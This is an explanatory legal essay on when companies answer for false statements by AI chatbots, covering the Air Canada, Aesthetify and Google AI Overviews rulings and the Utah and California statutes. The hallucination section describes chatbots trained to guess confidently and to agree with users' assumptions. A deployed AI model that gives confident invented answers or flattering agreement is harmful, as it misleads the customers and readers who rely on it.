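# AI-generated statements as company speech under consumer protection, advertising, financial and securities law

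## What does it mean to treat an AI system's statement as the company's own?

Companies now use generative AI systems to answer customers, write advertisements and explain financial products. When such a system produces a falsehood, courts and regulators must decide whether the company has made a false statement, even though no employee wrote the words. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a shop's website whether she can return a coat after wearing it, and the chatbot answers that every buyer may claim a full refund within sixty days. The shop has never offered that right. She buys the coat because of the answer, wears it for a month and brings it back, and the shop refuses to refund her.

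The chatbot's answer is a generated statement, meaning text or speech that a generative AI model produces without a person writing or approving the particular words. Lawyers use "attribution" to mean treating a statement as that of a particular person or company. A court that attributes the refund promise to the shop must still decide whether the shop owes anything. That depends on whether the promise was misleading, whether the rule at hand requires the shop to have been at fault, and what the customer or a public authority may demand.

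### How a false answer comes out of correct material

A language model builds an answer in small pieces, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text before it. That text can include the customer's question, the company's instructions and passages from the company's web pages. This procedure does not check the answer against the company's actual terms. Many companies give refunds, so a sentence granting one is a likely continuation, and it can appear even when the input included the correct terms. A false statement that arises this way, from technical limits and without anyone intending it, is called a hallucination.

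In April 2025, the chatbot of a German beauty clinic, Aesthetify, told users that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors without specialist training. In reply to further questions, the chatbot produced two specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and won at the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on 12 May 2026. According to the clinic, its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own web pages and FAQs, and nobody disputed that these contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. The site did advertise that other doctors at the clinic held specialist titles, which may have been enough to make the wrong answer likely.

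*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. A model that could write only valid sentences could also tell valid sentences from plausible false ones, so writing is at least as hard as sorting the valid from the false. They also show that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at this sorting. Facts that follow no pattern are the worst case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A small shop's returns policy is much like a birthday, because a model can't work it out from text about other shops.

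The second stage, post-training, refines the model, often with the aim of reducing hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods persist after this stage because most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, so developers who tune their models to score well are tuning them to guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so post-training may also teach a chatbot to agree with customers who hope for a refund. The same paper reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Because that result concerns all possible questions taken together, a shop can still make its chatbot reliable about returns, if necessary by having it give only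 the official text.

### Developers, deployers and three situations

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) separates two causes that Kalai and colleagues had named together: the model cannot retrieve the fact, and its training rewards it for answering anyway. The distinction matters in practice because different companies can fix the two faults. A shop can supply the missing fact by giving the chatbot its returns policy, but it can do little about the model's tendency to guess, which comes from the company that trained it.

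That company is the developer, which means anyone who trains or supplies a model or a general assistant. The shop is a deployer, which means it uses an AI system in its own business. Other firms may be involved between them, such as the IT firm that configured the Aesthetify chatbot. Contracts usually divide the risk among these businesses, but the customer is not a party to those contracts. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely under English law to be liable for foreseeable harm than the developer of a general-purpose model that somebody else put to an unforeseeable use.

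The legal questions also depend on what the company was doing when the system produced the falsehood. The refund promise and the Aesthetify case both involve statements about a company's own goods or terms. In such cases, the company knows the truth, can check the system's answer against it, and profits when customers believe a flattering mistake.

With a general assistant such as ChatGPT, the answer is the product. People ask about medicines, tax, history and their neighbours, and on most of these subjects the developer has no special knowledge and nothing to sell apart from the assistant. It is much harder to say whether a wrong answer about a solvent's boiling point is a misleading commercial statement, a poor product or simply an error than to say whether a shop misdescribed its own refunds.

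Statements to investors or financial clients, such as a broker's chatbot recommending a fund or a listed company's AI-drafted report, raise further problems because the audience stakes money on them and special rules govern who may speak to that audience and how. A person often signs or approves the text, which weakens any argument that nobody is responsible for the words. But securities fraud rules commonly require a guilty state of mind, which someone has to find even though software produced the sentence. The situations can overlap. For example, a bank's chatbot that misquotes the bank's fees is describing the company's own terms to a financial client.

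### Routes of attribution

A chatbot has no legal personality, so it cannot owe a debt or be a defendant. As *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) puts it, either the user or the company is therefore responsible when a chatbot's words cause harm. Courts and commentators have given several reasons for holding the company responsible.

The most direct basis for treating an AI system's statement as the company's own is the company's conduct. Aesthetify argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, on statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind any given answer. The Hamm judges accepted that no one had decided on the individual answers but still found the company responsible, because people had decided to run the chatbot on the site in that configuration. They relied on a 2021 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated the output of an automatic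 contract generator as the act of the company offering it. The comparison is imperfect because the generator assembled blocks of text that people had written beforehand, so someone had approved every clause. The Hamm court conceded that the chatbot might differ on this point.

The judgment relies more on the clinic's control over a tool. The judges described the chatbot as a technical means that the clinic used to communicate with potential patients and over which it had sufficient power. As evidence, they cited the clinic's response to the complaint. It had the chatbot reprogrammed without difficulty, adding an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist and a filter that suppressed the word. This power was enough to prevent the falsehood, which is what the court cared about, although blocking a topic is cruder than controlling what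 a system says about it. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on contract law and the bots that collect web pages for AI companies, also makes the tool argument, reasoning that bots which are not agents must be mere tools because they do only what their deployers program them to do. The Hamm court's reasoning doesn't depend on that premise, which fits a page collector better than a language model, whose sentences nobody programs.

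Agency law, the rules on when one person can bind another, offers another way to treat an AI system's statement as the company's own. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship in which a principal and an agent both consent that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object that software cannot consent and does not fear the legal penalties that discipline human agents. They conclude that AI agents are tools, and that agency law is better used as a list of harms to avoid than applied to them directly.

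That objection may not apply to apparent authority, the power a principal leads outsiders to believe it has given an agent. Actual authority is the power the principal really gave. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a US teaching text, actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, and apparent authority on the outsider's. A customer can hold such a belief even if the chatbot has none. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues on this basis that a company that gives a chatbot its branding and an official customer-service role should stand by what the chatbot promises, and that courts need no new doctrine to require this.

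For apparent agency to apply, the customer's belief that the chatbot can act for the company must come from something the company did. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency*, which US federal judges in the western states can use, rules out apparent agency that rests solely on the acts of the supposed agent. A chatbot's own assurance that it may grant refunds is therefore not enough, though the shop's decision to place it at the refunds desk might be. The customer's reliance must also be reasonable. Hinojosa describes a social media post about a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour talking a chatbot into an 80% discount, then ordered goods worth thousands of pounds. The business cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A customer who worked that hard for a discount would struggle to argue that she took it for the shop's ordinary price. The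 Hamm judges left open whether a company is responsible for falsehoods that a user provokes with loaded questions.

A simpler approach treats the chatbot as content on the company's website, no different from a static page. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian claim over a fare refund. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert body whose statements do not bind courts, reached a similar view in its July 2026 statement on liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales. As Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises it, if a business represents that the information and facilities on its site have its authority, a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as made by the business or on its behalf. The taskforce rejected vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers answer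 for their employees' wrongs, because a tool is not a person who can commit one. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the taskforce left open how to treat AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own and harm to which several AI systems in one supply chain contribute.

All of these routes differ from responsibility for a third party's words. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) places generated answers in a decades-old battle over internet publishing, in which much has depended on whether a company was passing on what others had said. Under German unfair-competition law, for instance, the operator of an online marketplace where sellers write their own descriptions is liable for their violations only if it breached its own duty to check, supervise or intervene, as far as was possible and reasonable. Aesthetify asked for the same treatment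 and argued that it could not have foreseen the false answers. The court refused because a chatbot is not a third party and the clinic was liable for its own violation. A company therefore cannot escape liability for a statement treated as its own by arguing that someone else spoke and it took reasonable care. English law may keep a narrow exception. According to Slaughter and May, a person who merely passes on information as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

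### Fault

Once the statement counts as the shop's, the result depends on how much fault the rule requires. Under strict liability, the shop has broken the rule if the refund promise was false and likely to affect an ordinary customer's decision, even if the shop meant no deception and tested the chatbot carefully. The court applied strict liability in its order against Aesthetify. It added that the clinic would also have lost under a reasonable-care test, because patients were bound to ask about specialist titles and the error had proved easy to fix.

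Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. Under the Canadian tribunal's test, a customer must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the company made it negligently, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she lost something as a result. With a chatbot, the careless act is hard to locate. The UK taskforce suggests examining the design, testing and deployment decisions that allowed the output. For the shop, this might mean asking whether anyone tried a few questions about returns before the launch.

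Intent is the hardest to show. In English law, deceit is a false statement that the speaker does not believe and wants others to believe. According to Freshfields, the taskforce thinks a chatbot's falsehoods could amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended the output to be false or was reckless about whether it was true, and also intended someone to believe it. By definition, nobody intends a hallucination to be false, so recklessness is the likelier ground. For example, a shop begins to look reckless if it learns from complaints that its chatbot invents refunds and leaves it running.

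### Remedies, and who can claim them

An injunction orders a company to stop a practice from then on. The one against Aesthetify forbids the clinic to describe its directors as specialists in the ways its chatbot had. Before the suit, the clinic wrote to the consumer association that it had fixed the fault, but it did not sign an undertaking backed by a penalty, which German courts normally require before they consider the danger of repetition gone. If a company disobeys the injunction, a German court can punish it with a fine, here up to €250,000 for each breach, but unlike the injunction itself, the fine requires fault. Elsewhere, regulators and courts can also fine a company for the original violation. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a law firm's case note, listed the judgment as not final in June 2026, with an appeal to the Federal Court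 of Justice permitted.

Damages for a misrepresentation usually aim to put the customer where she would have been had no one made it, as the Canadian tribunal stated. If the coat buyer would otherwise not have bought the coat, she might recover its price less what it is still worth. She would not automatically get the sixty-day refund right, because she would be claiming compensation for a false statement, not performance of a promise. If apparent authority made the promise part of the contract, she could claim the refund itself, so the choice of route can change the sum. An injunction would not compensate her. In the Aesthetify case, the consumer association recovered €260 for the cost of its warning letter, and no patient was a party.

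Consumer law protects those a statement is addressed to, while defamation law, which also figures in disputes over AI output, protects those it describes. The May 2026 judgment of the LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court, falls into the second category because the claimants were companies that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, had described falsely. One statement can harm both groups. If the shop's chatbot wrongly says that a rival's coats contain a banned dye, the rival can complain of harm to its reputation, and a customer who paid more for the shop's own coat to avoid the dye can complain that the shop misled her.

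## Can a company deny responsibility for its own customer chatbot?

Air Canada and the German beauty clinic Aesthetify both argued that they were not responsible for what their chatbots had told website visitors, and both lost. Each had correct information elsewhere on its website. Lawyers now cite the two decisions together, but they rest on different reasoning, and the Canadian one settles less than people might expect from its fame.

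### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because a close relative has died. When Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about them, it replied that customers who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue by completing a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims made after the trip.

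Moffatt bought a ticket for 794.98 Canadian dollars that day and a return ticket for $845.38 five days later. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and kept writing to the airline until February 2023, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee pointed to the link and said that Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund.

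Moffatt brought an $880 claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and decided this one on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, including Hinojosa's, present Rivers's paraphrase as Air Canada's own argument. The airline's actual claim was broader and would also have freed it from liability for information from its telephone staff. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on the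 website.

Moffatt had not named a legal claim, so Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a customer. The chatbot's answer was wrong, as the linked page showed, and Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada replied that the right answer was on another page, but it could not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. For the same reason, Rivers found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot. On loss, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, which was consistent with Moffatt's phone call about the discount and prompt application for it.

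Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless without examining how it had built or tested the chatbot, because the airline supplied no evidence about the system, not even what kind it was. The conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have picked from prewritten answers. If so, *Moffatt* did not concern a generated statement, although Rivers's reasoning about the website would cover one. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as possible signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots on their own sites state. In the Canadian case, this describes the result better than the rule, because an airline that submitted test records could at least have argued that it had been careful. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms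 on which it carries passengers, but did not file the relevant part, so Rivers did not have to decide whether such a term could protect it.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. To work out the damages, Rivers compared what Moffatt had paid with what two $380 fares would have cost after taxes and charges. (The sums contain two slips of ten dollars each, both at Moffatt's expense. The correct figure was $670.88.)

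That figure is also what Moffatt would have received if Air Canada had kept the chatbot's promise. Damages for misrepresentation do not normally include the promised benefit, and Rivers found that Moffatt would not have bought those tickets at full price without the false answer. Rivers still arrived at the value of the promise by treating $380 as the market value of the fare.

Moffatt could have recovered the same sum more directly under apparent authority. On that theory, Air Canada led customers to believe that the chatbot could state the refund terms by placing it on its site as a source of customer support. Moffatt could then have claimed the promised refund without proving that anyone had been careless. Hinojosa defends this result on the ground that the company chooses the chatbot, sets its procedures and can monitor it, while a customer cannot tell at the time whether a promise is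 authorised. To companies that object that such liability would slow their adoption of the technology, Hinojosa answers that innovation does not deserve a subsidy if it works only by shifting costs onto consumers. Neither Rivers nor the German judges relied on apparent authority, however, so for chatbots it remains a proposal.

### Aesthetify's specialist titles

The German case did concern a system that composed its own answers. On 3 April 2025 a user asked Aesthetify's chatbot three questions about the clinic's managing directors, who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The chatbot said yes when asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked which specialist title they held, it said they were specialists in aesthetic medicine, and when asked simply whether they were specialists, it called them specialists in aesthetic treatments. Only the first title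 exists, and nothing in the clinic's own texts gave it to either director. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent a warning letter a week later. The clinic immediately switched the chatbot off, had it reworked, and replied that the answers had been a regrettable technical mishap. Under German law, suits of this kind by consumer associations start in a higher regional court, so the Higher Regional Court of Hamm heard the case first, and only the Federal Court of Justice is above it. The defendant was the company, so DLA Piper's headline saying that the court "holds doctors liable" is imprecise. A court could order the two directors' detention only if the company culpably breaches the injunction.

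German unfair-competition law forbids misleading commercial practices and defines a commercial practice as a person's conduct that promotes a business. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers were not any person's conduct. It added that no one could tell whether a particular error came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or a combination of these.

The judges read "conduct" broadly to include what a person does by technical means, a reading supported by the 2021 ruling on the contract generator. They found that Aesthetify had set the limits within which the chatbot worked, because it decided to run the chatbot and could tell it how to answer, as the later instruction and word filter showed.

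Aesthetify also invoked the "black box" problem, that outsiders cannot follow how the system reaches an answer. The judges accepted this but held that it made no legal difference. The contract generator had also handled each request without human involvement. The clinic was responsible even though an IT contractor had configured the chatbot, because a business is liable for its contractors under German unfair-competition law. The judges also remarked that the chatbot drew chiefly on data provided for it. This is the weakest part of their reasoning, since both sides agreed that the clinic's texts were correct, but the comparison with the generator does not depend on it.

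The clinic compared itself with a marketplace operator and also cited a 2013 Federal Court of Justice ruling on Google's autocomplete suggestions. Under that ruling, a search engine operator is liable for suggestions that violate someone's personal rights only if it has breached a duty to check them. The Hamm judges replied that this kind of liability, for contributing to an interference with another person's rights, no longer applies in unfair-competition law.

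The judges then assumed for the sake of argument that the clinic was right about the law, and still ruled against it. People who are considering a cosmetic procedure obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, not least because the media have reported on botched operations for years. Aesthetify knew this, since it advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic. It denied this advertising at first and conceded it eight days before the hearing. A conscientious company would have expected the question and foreseen that the chatbot might hallucinate the answer. The repair had been easy, so the clinic could reasonably have made it before the launch. They also rejected the clinic's claim that consumers know chatbots make mistakes.

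This alternative holding makes the judgment harder to overturn, but it rests on the facts of this case. A clinic whose chatbot misstated something obscure could still argue that the case would have gone differently under a reasonable-care test.

The judges could leave open whether a company is liable for false answers that a user provokes, because they found the three questions neither slanted nor suggestive. That finding is right by ordinary standards, since patients often ask such questions. Yet the first question contained the false title and invited a yes, and the second assumed that the directors had a title. Language models tend to go along with a user's assumptions, so ordinary wording can lead to a false answer even when the user doesn't intend it. If courts later excuse companies for provoked answers, they will have to consider the user's intent, because the wording alone will not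 distinguish a trap from a normal enquiry.

According to CMS, the court permitted an appeal because the questions about attributing a chatbot's false answers were new. It is unclear whether Aesthetify filed one. DLA Piper wrote in June that the case "remains on appeal", but this may only mean that an appeal was permitted. German procedure gives the losing party one month from service of the full judgment to appeal, and at most six months from its announcement, so by December 2026 the judgment is either before the Federal Court of Justice or final.

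### Control over a topic and control over an answer

The judges inferred more from the repair than it shows. Aesthetify could stop its chatbot from using a particular word once somebody had complained about it, but that does not show the clinic could have prevented the next false claim, perhaps about how long a treatment lasts or what it costs. *A chatbot gone astray*, from the German law firm HÄRTING, similarly argues that a company can hardly foresee every answer when it sets up an assistant, and will probably learn of a violation only from the faulty output itself. The filter also stopped the chatbot from using the word accurately to tell patients which doctors at the clinic did hold specialist titles.

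The gap hardly matters for the remedy in this case. The injunction covers three descriptions of two people, which a filter can block, and any later fine requires fault. Control over the topic is enough to comply with such an order. The gap would matter more if a patient claimed damages or a regulator imposed a penalty for the first false answer, because the company would then pay for a sentence it had no particular reason to expect.

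German law treats a chatbot more strictly than an online marketplace because a marketplace listing is written by a seller, whom a customer or a consumer association can sue. Nobody else is responsible for a chatbot's answer in the same way. The IT contractor built the system on the clinic's behalf and had no offer of its own to make to patients. Control does not explain the difference, since a marketplace can delete a seller's listing about as easily as a clinic can filter a word, and it still does not count as the author of the seller's false description. The finding that a chatbot is not a third party therefore supports the judgment better than the finding about control does.

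The rules for employees support the same view. German unfair-competition law holds a shop responsible for what its sales assistants do in its business, even though it does not control each sentence they speak. The shop has chosen to deal with customers through them, and a company that uses a chatbot for this has made a comparable choice. The chatbot's statements are also usually about subjects the company knows better than anyone else, such as its prices, terms or directors' qualifications.

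The difference between the two grounds would matter for a company that buys a ready-made chatbot it cannot adjust. The Hamm court's stated test is that the operator has sufficient influence over the system and sets it in motion. Such a company could argue that it lacks sufficient influence. If responsibility follows from the choice to use the chatbot, that argument fails, because the company could have left the chatbot off its site. The court did not have to decide this, because Aesthetify's contractor had reconfigured the system without difficulty.

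### Statutes against the "AI did it" defence

Utah and California have barred by statute the argument that the AI, and not the company, was responsible. Utah acted first, with a section of the Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024) on how generative AI affects liability for breaches of consumer protection law, in force from 1 May 2024. The Utah Legislature (2025) re-enacted the clause with effect from May 2025, and lawmakers amended and renumbered it in 2026. Under the present version, in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it is no defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped to further the violation.

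The clause applies only to statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection administers and enforces. Under those statutes, a company cannot defend itself by blaming the AI, but the division must still prove a violation, including knowledge or intent where the statute requires it. The company can also still argue that the statement was true or that no statute prohibited it. Utah defines generative AI as a system that produces unscripted output with little or no human oversight, so the clause does not cover a chatbot that only repeats prepared answers. Even without the clause, a company would struggle to disown answers that its own people wrote.

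The same chapter requires a business to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask. Under a safe harbour, the business faces no enforcement action for breaching this duty if its chatbot discloses that it is AI at the outset and throughout the conversation. The safe harbour covers only the disclosure duty, so if a chatbot introduces itself as an AI and then invents a refund policy, the company is just as liable for that policy as it would be without the disclosure. Violations of the chapter itself carry fines of up to $2,500 each, and up to $5,000 for each breach of an order. According to Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI-Focused Consumer Protection Bill*, the 2024 act gave individuals no right to sue under it.

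California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies in private lawsuits and is much broader, because it is not limited to generative AI or consumer law. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not plead that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts it took effect on 1 January 2026.

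The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis prepared for Assembly members, describes the bill as "largely preemptive" because no court had yet tested the autonomy defence. Companies facing claims over AI had instead invoked the constitutional protection of free speech or Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post, or had denied that the claimant could prove negligence. The statute leaves all of those arguments available.

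The analysis illustrates the change with a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars and skips some of the recommended tests. One of the cars meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping and injures a pedestrian. The company can no longer argue that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause that breaks the link between its poor testing and the injury. The pedestrian must still prove the poor testing. The company may argue that the car's manufacturer shares the fault because it fitted no manual override, and a court can then reduce the damages the company owes in proportion to the manufacturer's share.

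TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability because it would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The enacted text addresses most of this objection by expressly preserving every other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, or that someone else was partly at fault. A California shop whose chatbot invents a refund right could still argue that it had tested the chatbot carefully, that the customer had not relied on the answer or that the supplier had misconfigured the system.

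The statute is least clear on foreseeability. According to the legislative analysis, the bill is meant to bar the argument that an AI system acted unforeseeably, yet the enacted text lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. A company therefore may not argue that the chatbot acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have expected what the chatbot did, and the two arguments will often rest on the same facts. Much will depend on how broadly a court describes the event. Hardly anyone could predict that a chatbot would credit two particular doctors with a title that does not exist, but it is easy to predict that a chatbot will sometimes invent an answer to a common question. The Hamm judges described the risk in the second way in their alternative holding. If US courts do the same, the foreseeability defence will help companies mainly with strange questions and unusual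 harms. In June 2026 DLA Piper knew of no US decision on a company's liability for commercial misstatements by a chatbot on its own website.

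## Is a general assistant's answer its developer's own statement?

The developer of a general assistant, unlike a clinic with a chatbot on its website, does not choose the subject of an answer and usually sells nothing that the answer describes. Consumer law deals mainly with statements that promote a business, so it does not easily cover a wrong answer about another company's goods. Developers can also compare themselves with search engines or with companies that host what other people post. The law gives both some protection from liability for other people's words.

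### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google relied on that comparison before LG München I, which ruled against the company on 28 May 2026. The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview above the usual links. Google's autocomplete suggests that word to people who type the shop's name.

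The overview began with "yes". It described the shop as known for dubious business practices, accused it of luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A repeat search six days later produced a similar text with a new accusation about bills for services supposedly agreed by phone. Both texts tied the publishers to companies they had no connection with. The first linked source was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publishers. One overview gave a similar-sounding company name as the shop's alias, so the system had probably merged the two businesses.

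The publishers' lawyers sent a warning letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still returned much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

Under a 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, a search engine that lists other people's pages only contributes to any violation of rights they contain. It does not have to check the pages in advance and must act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that an overview also just displays other people's information automatically. It added that the complaint had shown no obvious violation, citing customer reviews that described unfulfilled subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders.

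The judges classed the overviews as Google's own content. The overviews answered the question in their own words, sorted the accusations under headings that no linked page used, and gave readers advice on what to do. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Above all, the overviews contained accusations that appeared in none of the sources.

When a search engine invents an accusation, it is hard to argue that it is only passing on someone else's. But some of the accusations may have had a source. Google traced the complaints about poor customer service to online reviews, and the judges still treated them as Google's own because the overview used words that no reviewer had used. That goes considerably further than holding Google responsible for accusations its search engine invented. However, the overview stated the complaints as facts without mentioning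 that they came from reviewers, and a summary that reported them as customers' opinions might have fared better.

### Why the protections for search engines and hosts did not apply

The Federal Court of Justice had exempted search engines from a general duty to check the pages they list because people cannot use the internet sensibly without search engines, and because a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote those pages. The Munich judges found that neither reason applies to an AI overview. They reasoned that people can find their way with links alone, and that Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone.

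That comparison may have greater drawbacks than the judges assumed. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the AI start-up Oumi tested the overviews for the New York Times and found 91% of the answers accurate, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the accurate ones. If Google withheld every overview that its linked pages did not support, the accurate ones it withheld would make up about half of all overviews. It could instead look for better sources, but that takes more work than the comparison the judges had in mind.

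The EU's Digital Services Act shields companies that store users' content until they learn it is illegal, but this protection did not cover Google because it was doing more than hosting. The judges also noted that the act lets national courts order a company to stop a violation even when the protection applies, so this defence would not have prevented the injunction.

The publishers would also have had nobody else to sue, because the law firm had written nothing about them. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, a falsehood that took some investigation to expose would have stayed online. This argument is strong for claims that an overview invents, but weaker for claims it repeats from a website, because the victim can usually pursue the website's operator.

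The judges then considered a milder rule, under which Google would have to check an overview only after a complaint. They did not decide whether this rule applies, because the publishers had complained twice and Google still had not checked. They did reject limiting the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this duty to investigate complaints may matter more to search companies than whose words the overview contains. That is probably right in practice, because a developer that must compare every disputed answer with its sources needs staff and procedures, whatever the legal theory behind the duty.

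### The injunction and the appeal

Google may no longer state or spread claims that the main claimant runs scams, is connected with the other companies, lures people into subscriptions, bills them after phone calls that never happened, demands payment twice, changes names to escape identification, withholds paid digital content or ignores enquiries. The subsidiary obtained the same ban except for the phone calls, which the overviews had not attributed to it. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. The disputed texts had disappeared by then, but Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. The judges also refused to limit the ban to Germany.

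LG München I rejected two requests. It refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector because the claim was not damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. It also refused to ban the claim that the publishers sell subscriptions in dubious ways and collect debts, on the ground that neither overview contained it. This second refusal looks like an oversight, because the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends with a warning about a known scam involving both practices.

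In June 2026 Google announced that it would appeal. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way overviews generally work. The appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court of Munich. Interim proceedings cannot go on to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, so this dispute can get there only through a full lawsuit. That limit does not apply to the Hamm judgment on the clinic's chatbot.

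### From a company's reputation to a consumer's decision

The Munich publishers sued over their own reputation rather than as consumers, so the judgment gives no remedy to a reader who believed the overview and refused to pay a valid bill. Several of the rules it applied are specific to reputation law. For example, Google had to prove that the more damaging factual claims were true because they harmed the publishers' standing. A customer who says an assistant misled her would normally have to prove that the answer was false.

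The finding that the words were Google's own can carry over, since it did not depend on who was complaining. It applies even more easily to an assistant that answers from its trained model without searching the web. Such an assistant displays no third-party pages, so its developer cannot claim to be merely listing other people's statements. However, the developer would also have no linked pages to compare the answer with, and the judges relied partly on Google's ability to make that comparison.

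Consumer law requires a commercial practice as well as authorship. Four days after the Munich judgment, the Regional Court Berlin II ruled for Google on a similar question. A perfume maker had objected to AI Overviews that named cheaper "scent twins" of its branded perfumes and linked to the sellers. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that trademark law covers only the use of a brand in a company's own commercial communication. The Berlin judges found that users see the overviews as a format for finding information and know that the content comes from other websites and that Google sells no perfume. Every statement in those overviews linked to a matching search result.

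SKW Schwarz considers the two rulings compatible because the Munich overviews contained invented claims, while the Berlin ones stayed close to the search results. Another possible explanation is that a sentence can be Google's own statement without being Google's advertising, just as a newspaper is responsible for its restaurant review without promoting its own goods. If that is right, a consumer who relies on the Munich reasoning must still connect the false answer to somebody's sales.

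German unfair-competition law makes that connection somewhat easier than trademark law, because it also covers conduct that promotes another company's business. It might cover an assistant's false praise of a particular heater but would not cover a wrong boiling point for a solvent. The Berlin ruling does not settle this. According to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*, the unfair-competition claims failed because the perfume maker and Google do not compete, but a consumer association, like the one that sued the clinic, does not have to be a competitor to sue.

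A regional court in Frankfurt had already accepted in principle in September 2025 that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a competitor, but PPC Land reports that it dismissed the case because the overview turned out not to be false. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich decisions as converging on the principle that any company that places a generative system between itself and the public is responsible for the system's statements. That principle is too broad, because it leaves out the Berlin ruling and only the Hamm case concerned a company misinforming customers about itself.

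### Grok's post about Campact

The Hamburg order came eight months before the Munich judgment and involved simpler facts. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly through its own account on the social network X. In one answer, it stated that taxpayers fund Campact, a German campaign organisation that relies on private donations. On 23 September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited xAI from spreading this claim through the account.

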